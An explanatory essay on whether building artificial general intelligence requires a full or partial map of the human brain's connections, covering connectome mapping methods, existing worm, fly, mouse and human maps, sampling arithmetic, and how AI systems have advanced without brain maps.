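# Does AGI require the full connectome of the human brain, or only a fraction of it?

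## What a connectome is and how much of one has been mapped

A connectome is a map of the connections in a nervous system. The most detailed kind shows every nerve cell and every junction through which one cell signals to another, and little of the human brain has been mapped in that detail. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do, or learn to do, the range of intellectual tasks that people can, though definitions differ on how much the system must be able to do. Since the human brain can do all those tasks, some people expect that engineers will have to map it before they can build a machine with the same range. Others think that a sample of the wiring would be enough to reveal the principles, that a few regions matter far more than the rest, or that AI developers don't need brain maps at all.

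### Neurons, synapses and two kinds of map

A neuron, or nerve cell, collects signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own signal along another fibre, the axon. Axons meet other neurons at synapses, where the gap between the two cells is only 20 to 30 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide (Schons, 2025, *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*). A neuron can connect with thousands of others, many in distant parts of the brain, according to Viren Jain, who leads Google's brain-mapping team, and Harvard neuroscientist Jeff Lichtman in *From Pixels to Minds* (2026).

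The word "connectome" also covers a much coarser map, made by magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of living people. Diffusion MRI follows the movement of water along axons, which shows which regions of the brain are connected by large bundles of them. It works at roughly the scale of a millimetre. A cubic millimetre of human cortex holds about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses, so the map cannot show which cell connects to which. Maps made by injecting tracers into mouse brains have the same limit. *Connectomic Analysis of Brain Networks* notes that neither of two such maps measured single neurons or actual synapses.

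Schons describes a simulation that illustrates how the coarse map can be used. Jianfeng Feng and his team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, using an MRI scan of Feng's own brain to guide how densely the regions connect. The simulated brain signals correlated moderately with his real ones. But nobody had measured the wiring between the individual neurons, which is what arguments about AGI and the connectome are about.

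### How researchers make a synapse-level map

The clearest human example is a cubic millimetre of cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, which Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues (2024) describe in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*. Surgeons had removed the sample, named H01, from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy to reach the diseased tissue underneath. It looked normal under a light microscope, but the team could not rule out that the epilepsy or the drugs for it had altered its fine structure.

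The team first fixed the sample quickly to preserve it, stained it with heavy metals that show up under an electron beam, and embedded it in resin. They then cut it into 5,019 slices, averaging 33.9 nanometres thick, and collected the slices on tape. The slices had to be this thin because the finest nerve fibres are only tens of nanometres across, and neighbouring fibres would blur together in a thicker slice.

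An electron microscope with 61 beams then photographed the slices at four nanometres per pixel, which took 326 days, according to Jain (2024) in *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*. The images took up 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes. Losing several slices in a row can ruin the tracing of fibres that run through the gap. When Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) mapped a similar volume of mouse brain for *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, people watched the cutting machine in round-the-clock shifts for twelve days.

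Some laboratories photograph the top of a solid block instead, shave off a thin layer and photograph the newly exposed surface. A newer method, expansion microscopy, uses a light microscope rather than an electron microscope. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells it to as much as 20 to 40 times its original size, which makes the fine fibres visible. They can also attach fluorescent labels to molecules of interest, which may matter more than the money saved on microscopes.

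Software then aligns the images into a volume and traces the cells. For H01 the main tool was a flood-filling network, a neural network that starts from a seed point inside a cell and fills outward through the images. This leaves many cell fragments. To test whether two neighbouring fragments belong together, the network fills again from each one, and the software joins them if the results match. Another network finds the synapses and sorts them into excitatory ones, which make the receiving cell more likely to fire, and inhibitory ones, which make it less likely to.

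The last and slowest step is proofreading. The software makes split errors, where it breaks one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, where it fuses two neurons into one. Proofreading a set of 104 H01 cells took an average of 504 split corrections and 257 merge corrections per cell. Schons estimates that proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a complex mouse neuron. Shapson-Coe and colleagues judged that no single laboratory could proofread all of H01, and they opened the job to outside volunteers. Their synapse detector also missed 11% of the excitatory synapses and 35% of the inhibitory ones in the axons that people checked. People have corrected only a small part of H01, so it is "mapped" in a weaker sense than the fly brains below, where they have proofread nearly everything.

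### The maps that exist

The first connectome was that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published it in 1986, after tracing the cells by hand through thousands of electron microscope images. Jain says the work took sixteen years, but in a later essay he and Lichtman say it took a decade. Methods have since improved, and by 2021 researchers had completed the connectomes of eight more worms in two years.

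The next maps were of insect brains. Live Science's *1st complete map of an insect's brain contains 3,016 neurons* reports 3,016 neurons and 548,000 synapses in a fruit fly larva. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) published the whole brain of an adult female fly in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, the main paper of the FlyWire project. The wiring occupies 0.0175 cubic millimetres of tissue, about a sixtieth of the volume of the human sample. FlyWire has two synapse totals, which people mix up. Software detected around 130 million synapses in the whole brain, and 54.5 million of these connect the 139,255 neurons in the finished map.

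The newest of these maps is of a male fruit fly. HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025) announced a first release in October 2025, and *Cell* published the study on September 3, 2026. The map covers the brain and the nerve cord (the fly's version of a spinal cord), with more than 166,000 neurons in all, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call it the largest brain map to date. It has the most neurons of any complete map, though the mouse sample has more synapses. ilSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* puts the male fly's connections at about 125 million, while The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* reports more than 300 million. They may be counting different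 things, as FlyWire's two totals do, but neither article explains its figure.

No one has mapped a whole mammalian brain. The mouse data come from the MICrONS project. Unlike the other teams, its researchers showed the living mouse videos and recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons before cutting up the tissue, so that they could later match each cell's activity to its connections. The reconstruction holds more than 200,000 cells, but not all of them are neurons. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, a study of the same mouse, puts the number of excitatory neurons with detailed structures at roughly 60,000.

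The same confusion surrounds the figure of 57,000 for H01, which is a count of all cells, not just neurons. Shapson-Coe and colleagues counted 57,180 cells with nuclei: 16,087 neurons, 32,315 glia (the brain's non-neuronal support cells), 8,100 blood vessel cells, and a few hundred that fit none of these groups. Reading the total as a neuron count overstates the number of neurons more than threefold.

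| Nervous system | Extent | Neurons | Synapses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, 1986 | Whole | 302 | About 10,000 | Jain; Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Fruit fly larva, 2023 | Whole brain | 3,016 | 548,000 | Live Science |
| Adult female fly, 2024 | Whole brain | 139,255 | 54.5 million between mapped neurons | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Adult male fly, 2026 | Brain and nerve cord | Over 166,000 | Press reports differ | Live Science |
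| Mouse visual cortex, 2025 | About 1 mm³ | Part of 200,000+ cells | 0.5 billion | Bae and colleagues |
| Human temporal cortex, 2024 | About 1 mm³ | 16,087 | 149.9 million | Shapson-Coe and colleagues |

### How small the human sample is

The human brain has upward of 86 billion neurons and some 100 trillion synapses, the totals that Gawrylewski (2026), in *The brain, solved*, gives. The neuron count goes back to the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel. The synapse count is a round number and could be off by a fair amount. Dividing H01's synapses by it gives

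1.5 × 10⁸ / 10¹⁴ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁶,

or one and a half millionths of a human connectome. Given how rough the total is, "between one and two millionths" is about as precise as anyone should be.

The share of neurons is much smaller, at 16,087 out of 86 billion, or about one in five million. The two fractions differ because neurons are spread unevenly through the brain. According to the figure Schons uses, about 68 billion of them are in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the head, while H01 comes from the much sparser cortex.

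The claim that a tenth of the connectome would be enough is ambiguous unless it is clear what is being counted and which part of the brain it comes from. Ten percent of the synapses would be 10 trillion, or about 67,000 samples the size of H01. Ten percent of the neurons would be 8.6 billion, as many as in 120 whole mouse brains, and all of them could come from the cerebellum, with none from the cortex.

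### What the map leaves out

Even a complete map of this kind shows only which neurons connect, where, and through how many synapses. The synaptic weight, or strength of a synapse's effect, has to be inferred from clues such as the synapse's size. The map does not show which receptors are on the receiving side of a synapse, or which ion channels (the pores that govern when a neuron fires) a cell has. It also omits neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin, which can change how a whole circuit behaves without visibly changing the wiring, and neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act at a distance from the synapse. Glia appear in the images, and in H01 they outnumber neurons two to one, but a graph of neurons and synapses leaves them out. Because the map is a snapshot of dead tissue, it does not show the learning algorithm, the rule by which the brain changes its connections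 with experience. Software can fill a few of these gaps. FlyWire, for example, includes predictions of which neurotransmitter each neuron releases. A molecularly annotated connectome, which would also record cell types and the molecules at synapses, would fill more, but Schons knew of none in October 2025. Jain and Lichtman, who have spent years making these maps, accept that a purely structural one gives "an incomplete picture of brain function".

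### Necessary, sufficient or useful

"AGI needs the connectome" can mean several things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

A connectome is *necessary* for AGI if nobody could build AGI without one. The claim that it is necessary is very strong, because a single AGI built by a team that never looked at a wiring map would refute it, even if neuroscientists later learned a lot from the maps.

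A connectome is *sufficient* if people who had it could build AGI from it with no further discovery about the brain. What a connectome leaves out, described in the last section, bears directly on this, and so do attempts to simulate the worm. The worm's wiring has been public since 1986, but Schons, a brain emulation enthusiast, says digital worms still behave in limited and often inaccurate ways. I don't think this is decisive, because the worm projects had little money and lacked much of the data on how the cells behave. Still, it is poor evidence that wiring is enough. How much of the map is sufficient also depends on the plan, since copying a brain cell by cell takes far more of it than learning a few design principles and building something else.

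A connectome is merely *useful* if it would make AGI come sooner, cost less or work better. Carlos Ribeiro, who helped make the male fly map, thinks the fly's wiring could suggest principles for more efficient artificial systems. He could be right even if a connectome is neither necessary nor sufficient for building AGI.

How much of the map is needed is a further question. Someone can believe that ten percent would be enough and still expect AI developers to reach AGI first with no map at all, because the belief is only about sufficiency. "AGI requires the full connectome" is a claim of necessity, so anyone defending it has to show that every route to AGI that uses less of the map will fail.

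## The case that about ten percent would be enough

The argument that a tenth of the connectome would be enough has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Brain wiring is repetitive. The same kinds of circuit turn up again and again.
2. A small set of principles makes that wiring intelligent, perhaps a learning algorithm and some rules for how regions connect.
3. Most of the other detail is either what one person happens to have learned or the way biology implements the principles, and an engineer can do without it.
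4. Therefore researchers will see the principles long before they finish the map.

This argument doesn't give a percentage. Going from "long before they finish" to "at about ten percent" requires a further argument, which nobody seems to have published. The ten percent figure has no known author or derivation, and it may just be a round number that people use to mean a small part.

The ten percent figure is unrelated to the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains. That myth is false, since scans show activity throughout the brain and damage to almost any part of it causes some loss. Even if it were true, it would describe how much of the brain is active, not how much of the wiring an engineer has to see to build AGI.

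### Who has argued for the premises

Several people have defended parts of the argument without the ten percent figure. In *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (2020), George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli, who worked at the AI company Vicarious, describe building AGI as "an exercise in finding the right set of inductive biases". An inductive bias is an assumption built into a learning system that lets it generalise from few examples, such as the assumption that an object keeps its shape when it moves. The researchers look to the brain for these biases. If AGI needs only a few of them, most of the connectome is unnecessary for building it.

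Anthony Movshon, a neuroscientist at New York University who studies vision, also says in *How to map the brain* (2019) that he doesn't need to know every synapse in a mouse or human brain, only the organizational principles behind the wiring. But he thinks a coarser map would show those principles, so his view supports mapping the whole brain coarsely rather than mapping a tenth of it in detail.

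*Synthetic Neuroscience*, a post on an AI forum, proposes building simplified models of animal brains and testing them against real animals on tasks such as foraging. The author says researchers would need to understand only "the important aspects" of the brain. When a model does clearly worse than the animal, they would go back to the biology to find what they left out. This at least gives them a way to tell when they have enough, which the ten percent claim lacks. The post's only percentage is for the share of neurons that should be of a certain type, and the author says it is made up.

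Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives the most developed version of this case in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, posted by September 2020. He starts by conceding to the pessimists that some of what the brain does may have no explanation simpler than a full simulation. He expects that evolution has used neurons as opportunistically as artificial evolution used the hardware in a 1996 experiment by Adrian Thompson. Thompson evolved a circuit on a reprogrammable chip that did its job with just 37 logic gates, which seemed too few. The circuit ran differently on supposedly identical chips because it relied on quirks of the hardware, such as electrical coupling between parts.

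His biological example is the stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters, a cluster of about thirty neurons that generates a rhythm. Neuroscientists have had its wiring diagram for a long time, and after decades of recording and modelling they still can't fully explain how it works. (Byrnes takes this from a book, *The Idea of the Brain*, and says he did not check its references.)

But the ganglion has a simple job. It produces a rhythm, which an engineer can write in a line of Python. Byrnes generalises that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what it does and why that helps, and then write ordinary code that does the same. He argues that a circuit is useful only because it exploits some regularity in the animal's surroundings, so that regularity should explain what the circuit does, however messy the cells are.

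Byrnes is most confident about the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex. He sees it as a fairly uniform system that learns patterns, predicts what comes next and chooses actions that bring reward. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he thinks evolution stored instincts that may have no tidy rationale. He therefore claims that human intelligence should be easier to understand than the nervous system of a 100-neuron worm. Researchers know which abilities they are trying to explain in human intelligence, such as holding a conversation or inventing a tool, but nobody knows which of the worm's many quirks help it survive. When a reader objected that these are two different standards of understanding, Byrnes agreed that, by the same standard, a human nervous system is far harder to understand than a worm's.

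The essay makes a good case that engineers can ignore much of the brain's detail, but it names no percentage, and it is hard to see how anyone could derive one from it. Byrnes expects to find the principles by combining neuroscience with psychology and knowledge of which algorithms are useful, not by reading them off a wiring map. His lobster example even counts against the last step of the ten percent argument, because the researchers had all of the wiring and still did not understand how it worked. He can reply that engineers who know the function don't need to know the workings, but then it isn't obvious why they need a tenth of the map either.

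One of his readers quotes a similar argument from the economist Robin Hanson, who says that the signals that matter in a biological signal processor are typically a tiny fraction of its physical degrees of freedom. His example is artificial ears, which work without simulating the physics of real ears. This is closer to a claim about fractions, but the fraction is of all physical detail, down to the motion of molecules. Someone could accept it and still believe that every synapse matters.

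Byrnes believes that people already vaguely understand how the neocortex produces intelligence, but he calls this a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" and admits that many neuroscientists expect the work to take centuries. A year later, in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), he assumed for the sake of argument that human intelligence has a "secret sauce" that looks like a learning algorithm. He said he didn't exactly believe this, and he offered no evidence for it there. The premise that a few principles account for most of human intelligence is therefore a serious but unproven hypothesis.

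### What "a tenth" could mean

The estimate that a tenth of the brain's synapses would fill about 67,000 samples the size of H01 assumes a total of 100 trillion synapses. *Revealing the Synaptic Hodology of Mammalian Neural Circuits With Multiscale Neurocartography* gives a total of 1,000 trillion, which would raise the estimate to about 670,000 samples. The lower total looks more plausible, because a typical brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would hold only about 180 trillion synapses even if all of it were as dense with them as H01.

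People who say "ten percent of the connectome" could also have quite different projects in mind.

**A random tenth of the neurons** would be scattered through the whole brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) calls mapping a subset like this "sparse connectomics". It saves a lot of tracing and proofreading but much less microscope time, because the chosen cells and their axons run throughout the brain, so the microscopes still have to cover all of it. The Allen Institute, which helped make the large mouse map, says the amount of data makes it impossible to image an entire human brain with electron microscopes. It is working on a lower-resolution method for following axons instead.

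**One connected tenth of the volume** would be a block of about 120,000 cubic millimetres, as much tissue as 240 mouse brains. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* estimates that $100 million worth of the fastest reported instruments would take 0.69 years to image one mouse brain with electron microscopy, or 0.014 years (about five days) with expansion microscopy. If imaging time is proportional to volume, the human block would take around 165 years with electron microscopy and a little over three with expansion microscopy, not including the time needed to trace the cells.

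A block keeps local circuits together. Nuno da Costa of the Allen Institute said in *How to map the brain* that a cubic millimetre seems enough to capture most of the local connections of the neurons at its centre. But the edge of the block cuts every axon that leaves it, so the map shows that a signal leaves the block but not where it goes.

**Complete maps of chosen regions** could cover a tenth of the brain, or much less. The choice of regions matters more than their total size, and researchers have to know in advance which regions are important. That requires a separate argument about what each region does.

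The claim may mean that AGI needs only a tenth of what we would learn from a full map. Nobody has a unit for measuring that knowledge. Jeff Lichtman told Nautilus that there is no point at which someone can suddenly say they understand the brain, just as there is none for New York City. Knowledge also wouldn't grow in proportion to the amount mapped. If the wiring is repetitive, we would learn far more from the first cubic millimetre of cortex than from the thousandth, so a tenth of the map could contain nearly all of the knowledge.

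No one has tried any of these on a human brain, and the mouse data are far short of ten percent, so any percentage proposed today has to come from theory. *Biggest Brain Map Ever Shows Mouse Neurons in Stunning Detail* (Naddaf, 2025) reports that the mouse map covers around 0.2% of the animal's brain, so a tenth of a mouse brain would take fifty maps of that size. A workshop report from the NIH BRAIN Initiative, the US government's brain research programme, says that the full implications of mapping a mammalian brain remain uncertain because nobody has collected data at that scale.

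### What sampling theory says

Suppose researchers pick a tenth of the neurons at random and map every connection among them. A connection appears in their map only if they picked the neurons at both ends, so the map includes only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the connections. The chance that they picked every neuron in a given pattern of three is 0.1³, or 0.1%, and for a pattern of four it is 0.01%.

They can detect more connections with the same sampled neurons by also recording the links between those neurons and their neighbours. *Counting Motifs with Graph Sampling* (2018), a statistics paper on estimating how often small patterns occur in a network, compares the two designs. With the added links, a connection shows up if the researchers picked at least one of its two neurons, which happens 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time. A triangle of three connected neurons shows up if they picked at least two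 of the three, which happens 2.8% of the time. In a brain, this requires following each sampled cell to its partners and identifying the partners well enough to notice when two sampled cells contact the same one.

Missing most of the connections may not matter, though, if the aim is to find the rules. Say researchers want to know how often one type of neuron connects to another nearby. They test 10,000 pairs and find a connection in 10% of them. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the truth, is

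√(0.1 × 0.9 / 10,000) = 0.003,

or 0.3 percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 9.4% and 10.6%. The size of the brain doesn't appear in the formula. An opinion poll works the same way, which is why a poll of a large country needs no more people than a poll of a small one.

About a hundred neurons supply 10,000 pairs, if each direction counts separately. The real error would be larger than 0.3 points, because pairs that share a neuron aren't independent. Neurons also come in many types. With 100 types, there are 10,000 combinations of sender and receiver, each with its own connection rate. Testing 10,000 pairs for every combination would take about 100 neurons of each type, or 10,000 in all. H01 contains more than that, though in real tissue some types are rare and many connected cells are far apart. Still, a tenth of the brain's neurons would be 860,000 times those 10,000,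 far more than needed to learn average connection rates.

A sample of the brain could miss a rare type of circuit. If that type is essential to intelligence and the brain has *k* copies of it, scattered independently, a sample that covers a fraction *f* of the volume misses all of them with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The table gives the chance that a tenth of the volume contains no copies, and the share of the volume that researchers would have to map for a 95% chance of including at least one.

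| Copies in the brain | Chance that a tenth misses them all | Share needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 6% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically zero | 0.0003% |

Ten percent is the right answer only if the rarest circuit that matters has about 29 copies, and nobody has given a reason to think it does. If it has a million copies, a single sample the size of H01 would more likely than not contain one. If it has only one copy, mapping a tenth of the brain would miss it nine times out of ten.

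The table also makes sampling look easier than it would be. It covers only one circuit type at a time. If there were a hundred essential types with fifty copies each, a tenth of the volume would miss at least one type about 40% of the time. Researchers would also have to notice that the copies they caught mattered. A tenth of the volume would contain an average of five of a type's fifty copies, and researchers would have to recognise those five as the same type of circuit among trillions of synapses.

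The biggest problem for a single connected block is that copies of a circuit type are not scattered independently through the brain. All the copies of a cerebellar circuit are in the cerebellum, so a block from elsewhere misses every one, however many there are. For a block, a tight cluster therefore counts as a single copy. Many small pieces from all over the brain would include more circuit types than one large block, but they would cut up the long-range wiring. For mouse brain mapping, the Wellcome foundation recommends one whole connectome as a reference and says researchers will need maps of many smaller pieces of mouse brain to get the most out of it.

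### Sampling activity instead of wiring

Neuroscientists have faced a version of this problem for decades, since they record only a tiny share of the neurons involved in a behaviour. The activity they record usually looks simple, because a few underlying patterns account for most of what hundreds of neurons do. The number of these patterns is the "dimensionality" of the activity.

*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) examines whether recording more neurons would change what researchers find. It defines a measure of task complexity and finds that the number of neurons researchers must record grows with the logarithm of that measure, so squaring the complexity only doubles the number. As *Tackling the subsampling problem to infer collective properties from limited data* (2022) explains, complexity goes up when a task lasts longer or varies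 over a wider range, and goes down when the activity changes only slowly over that range. The prediction matched recordings from motor cortex.

This is probably the best existing support for the idea that a small sample can reveal how a brain works. As with the polling arithmetic, the sample size needed depends on the task rather than the size of the brain, so it gives no fixed percentage either. It also requires the unrecorded neurons to be statistically similar to the recorded ones, which is the premise about repetition applied to activity.

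*Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (2026) reports that randomly connected networks produce activity with the same low dimensionality as real recordings. If so, low dimensionality alone doesn't show that researchers have found a principle behind the real wiring.

### Pruning a complete map

A small fraction of a connectome is clearly enough for some simulated tasks. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) searched computer simulations built from fruit fly connectomes for small sets of neurons that could still do a task. An earlier team had cut a simulation of walking down to 148 neurons. Mahdavi and colleagues confirmed that this small circuit still produced the walking rhythm and found that it stopped working if they removed even one or two more cells.

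They also tried a simulation of the male fly's whole central nervous system. The neurons that receive the input and drive the muscles failed the task in every run when used alone. The simulation passed with 93 more neurons, less than 0.1 percent of the fly's total. The pass mark was generous, though, because the simulation could lose up to 0.47 on a performance scale from zero to one and still pass.

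The researchers began with the complete map and removed neurons, so they could test which ones were enough. A defender of the ten percent claim might say that their result makes ten percent look too cautious, but someone who starts with a random tenth is in a much worse position. The 148-neuron circuit contains three interneurons, cells that pass signals between the inputs and the outputs, and the simulated fly can't walk properly if any one of them is missing. A random tenth of the fly's neurons would include all three only once in a thousand tries. The matching neuron on the other side of the body couldn't replace a missing one, even though it was of the same type, so repetition in the wiring diagram doesn't guarantee that the copies are interchangeable.

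Which circuit was sufficient also depended on the task and on how much error was allowed. When Mahdavi and colleagues changed only the task, their best solutions had 155 neurons for one task and 149 for the other. Apart from the cells that the search had to keep, the two solutions contained 11 neurons between them and shared only three. When the researchers allowed more error, other small circuits became good enough too. These results come from simulations, and the team does not claim that a real fly could manage with so few cells. But if the sufficient part of a fly's wiring depends on the task and on how well the fly has to do it, the same is likely to be true of the wiring needed for general intelligence, which covers a huge range of tasks.

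Learning a circuit's design requires only one good example of it, although copying the circuit requires every cell. The ten percent argument is about learning the design, so the fly results don't refute it. They do show that how much is enough depends on what the circuit will be used for.

The fraction of the map needed to reveal the principles therefore depends mostly on how repetitive the important wiring is. If the cortex repeats one basic circuit hundreds of thousands of times, and that circuit produces human intelligence, then ten percent is far more than necessary and a few cubic millimetres might be enough. If intelligence also depends on wiring that occurs only once per brain, ten percent is too little unless researchers already know where to look. *Progress Towards Mammalian Whole-Brain Cellular Connectomics* takes a position close to this second view, arguing that the circuits behind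 perception and behaviour are spread across the whole brain. Ten percent is the right figure only for a particular degree of repetition between these two cases, and the argument gives no reason to expect that degree.

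## The case that no connectome is needed

The ten percent argument assumes that engineers will get the design for AGI from the brain. The companies that build the most capable AI systems instead design a network, train it on an enormous amount of data and test what it can do, without tracing any neurons. If this method can reach AGI, then AGI requires none of the connectome.

### How developers build an AI system

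Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are the clearest example. Developers first choose an architecture, which specifies how many layers of artificial neurons the network has and how they pass numbers to each other. Most language models use the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translating between languages. Its central operation, attention, calculates how much each earlier word in a text should affect the processing of the current one.

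Developers then choose an objective, a number that training should make as small as possible. In the first stage, called pre-training, the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The penalty for each prediction is

−log *p*(correct next token),

where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 1% gives 4.6.

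The connection strengths, called weights, start as random numbers. After each batch of text, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the penalty, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly to lower the penalty. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. They usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts, such as computer code that passed its tests, more likely.

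OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the company's September 2026 model to years of research and heavy investment in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend), none of which requires measuring human synapses.

The developers didn't need a theory of intelligence either. *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence* (Poggio and Gabrieli, 2026) compares AI today to electricity between Volta in 1800 and Maxwell in 1864, when people could build useful devices but could not explain them. This counts against the ten percent argument, which assumes that people must learn the brain's principles before they can build something intelligent.

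Poggio and Gabrieli think that engineering without a theory is probably unsustainable, but the two principles they propose are mathematical. "Sparse compositionality" means that the things worth learning break down into simple steps, each of which depends on only a few inputs. "Genericity" means, roughly, that real learning problems contain strong, simple signals that guide training towards a good solution. They admit that genericity is more of a conjecture. Both principles concern what there is to learn, so they should apply to both brains and machines, and researchers can study them without mapping a brain.

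### What AI took from neuroscience

AI owes something to neuroscience, starting with the artificial neuron. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) traces it to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described each brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off, and argued that networks of such cells could perform simple calculations. They needed to know that neurons signal to each other and fire either fully or not at all, but not which neuron connects to which.

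Convolution, a technique for processing images, came from work on the visual cortex. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in cats' brains. Some cells, which they called simple, responded to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place. Others, which they called complex, responded to the same edge across a wider area. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each complex cell collects signals from several simple ones. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with alternating layers modelled on these two cell types, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a related network to read handwritten postal codes.

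A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so a filter that detects a vertical edge works anywhere. Hubel and Wiesel had inferred a similar arrangement in the visual cortex from electrical recordings, without a map of the synapses. Convolutional networks don't copy the cortex's wiring faithfully, since they use identical weights at every position and the cortex has no known way of keeping its synapses identical.

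With temporal-difference learning, the algorithm came before its match in the brain. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed it in the 1980s, drawing on psychologists' studies of how animals learn to expect rewards. A program estimates the value *V* of each situation, meaning the total reward it can expect from there on. After each step it calculates an error,

δ = *r* + γ*V*(next situation) − *V*(current situation),

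where *r* is the reward it has just received and γ is a number, usually a little below one, that makes later rewards count for less. If δ is positive, things went better than expected, and the program raises its estimate for the current situation.

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like δ. The cells fired when the monkey got juice unexpectedly. Once the monkey had learned that a signal predicted the juice, they fired in response to the signal instead, and they went quiet if the juice didn't arrive. Neuroscientists had used an idea from psychology and computer science to interpret the brain, and the evidence again came from electrodes.

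Backpropagation, which trains nearly all of today's systems, is based even less on biology. Neuroscientists have long doubted that the brain could use its standard form, because it sends precise error signals backwards through the same connections that carried the original signals forwards.

The dates nearly rule out any contribution from dense wiring maps to backpropagation or the transformer. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that popularised backpropagation in 1986, the year the roundworm's connectome appeared. Google researchers introduced the transformer seven years before anyone published the wiring of a whole adult fly brain. This history shows how far AI could advance without such maps, but it is weaker evidence about the future, since nobody could have borrowed ideas from maps that did not exist. A map of a mammalian brain might still be useful.

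### How far AI has got without brain maps

ARC-AGI-3, one of the best-known tests of general learning, puts an AI system into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the system has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra, because the result depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% on a harness that uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

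The lower score is the fair one for comparing companies, but the higher score better shows what Astra can do when it runs as its developer intended. On 96% of levels, Astra needed fewer actions in that setup than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, set this baseline by testing about 500 members of the public.

ARC Prize's *Results* also lists perfect or near-perfect scores for three companies' models from November 2026: 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These scores should not be compared with Astra's 62.7%, because they seem to come from the more generous harness. The same list gives GPT-6 a score of 99.95%, which fits that harness.

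ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which is much more than doing well at a set of games. ARC Prize's games also have fixed rules and definite goals, so they leave out much of what makes real life difficult.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure closer to paid work. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes to do tasks that the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, as about 4.9 hours, with an uncertainty range of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even its expanded set of tasks as almost saturated, meaning the tasks are nearly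 too easy to measure the latest models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The results on ordinary work are less impressive. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than forecasts based on METR's chart predict. He blames benchmark design, because benchmarks need answers that a computer can mark, which favours tidy tasks over messy ones.

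AI models' abilities are also uneven. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on Epoch's index of mathematical ability but scored 164 on its software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

Whether any of this amounts to AGI depends heavily on the definition. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who suggested in September that people may look back and decide that AGI arrived around then, perhaps with Astra. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI, but counts only intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. Even on those tasks, it finds the model well behind people in important areas.

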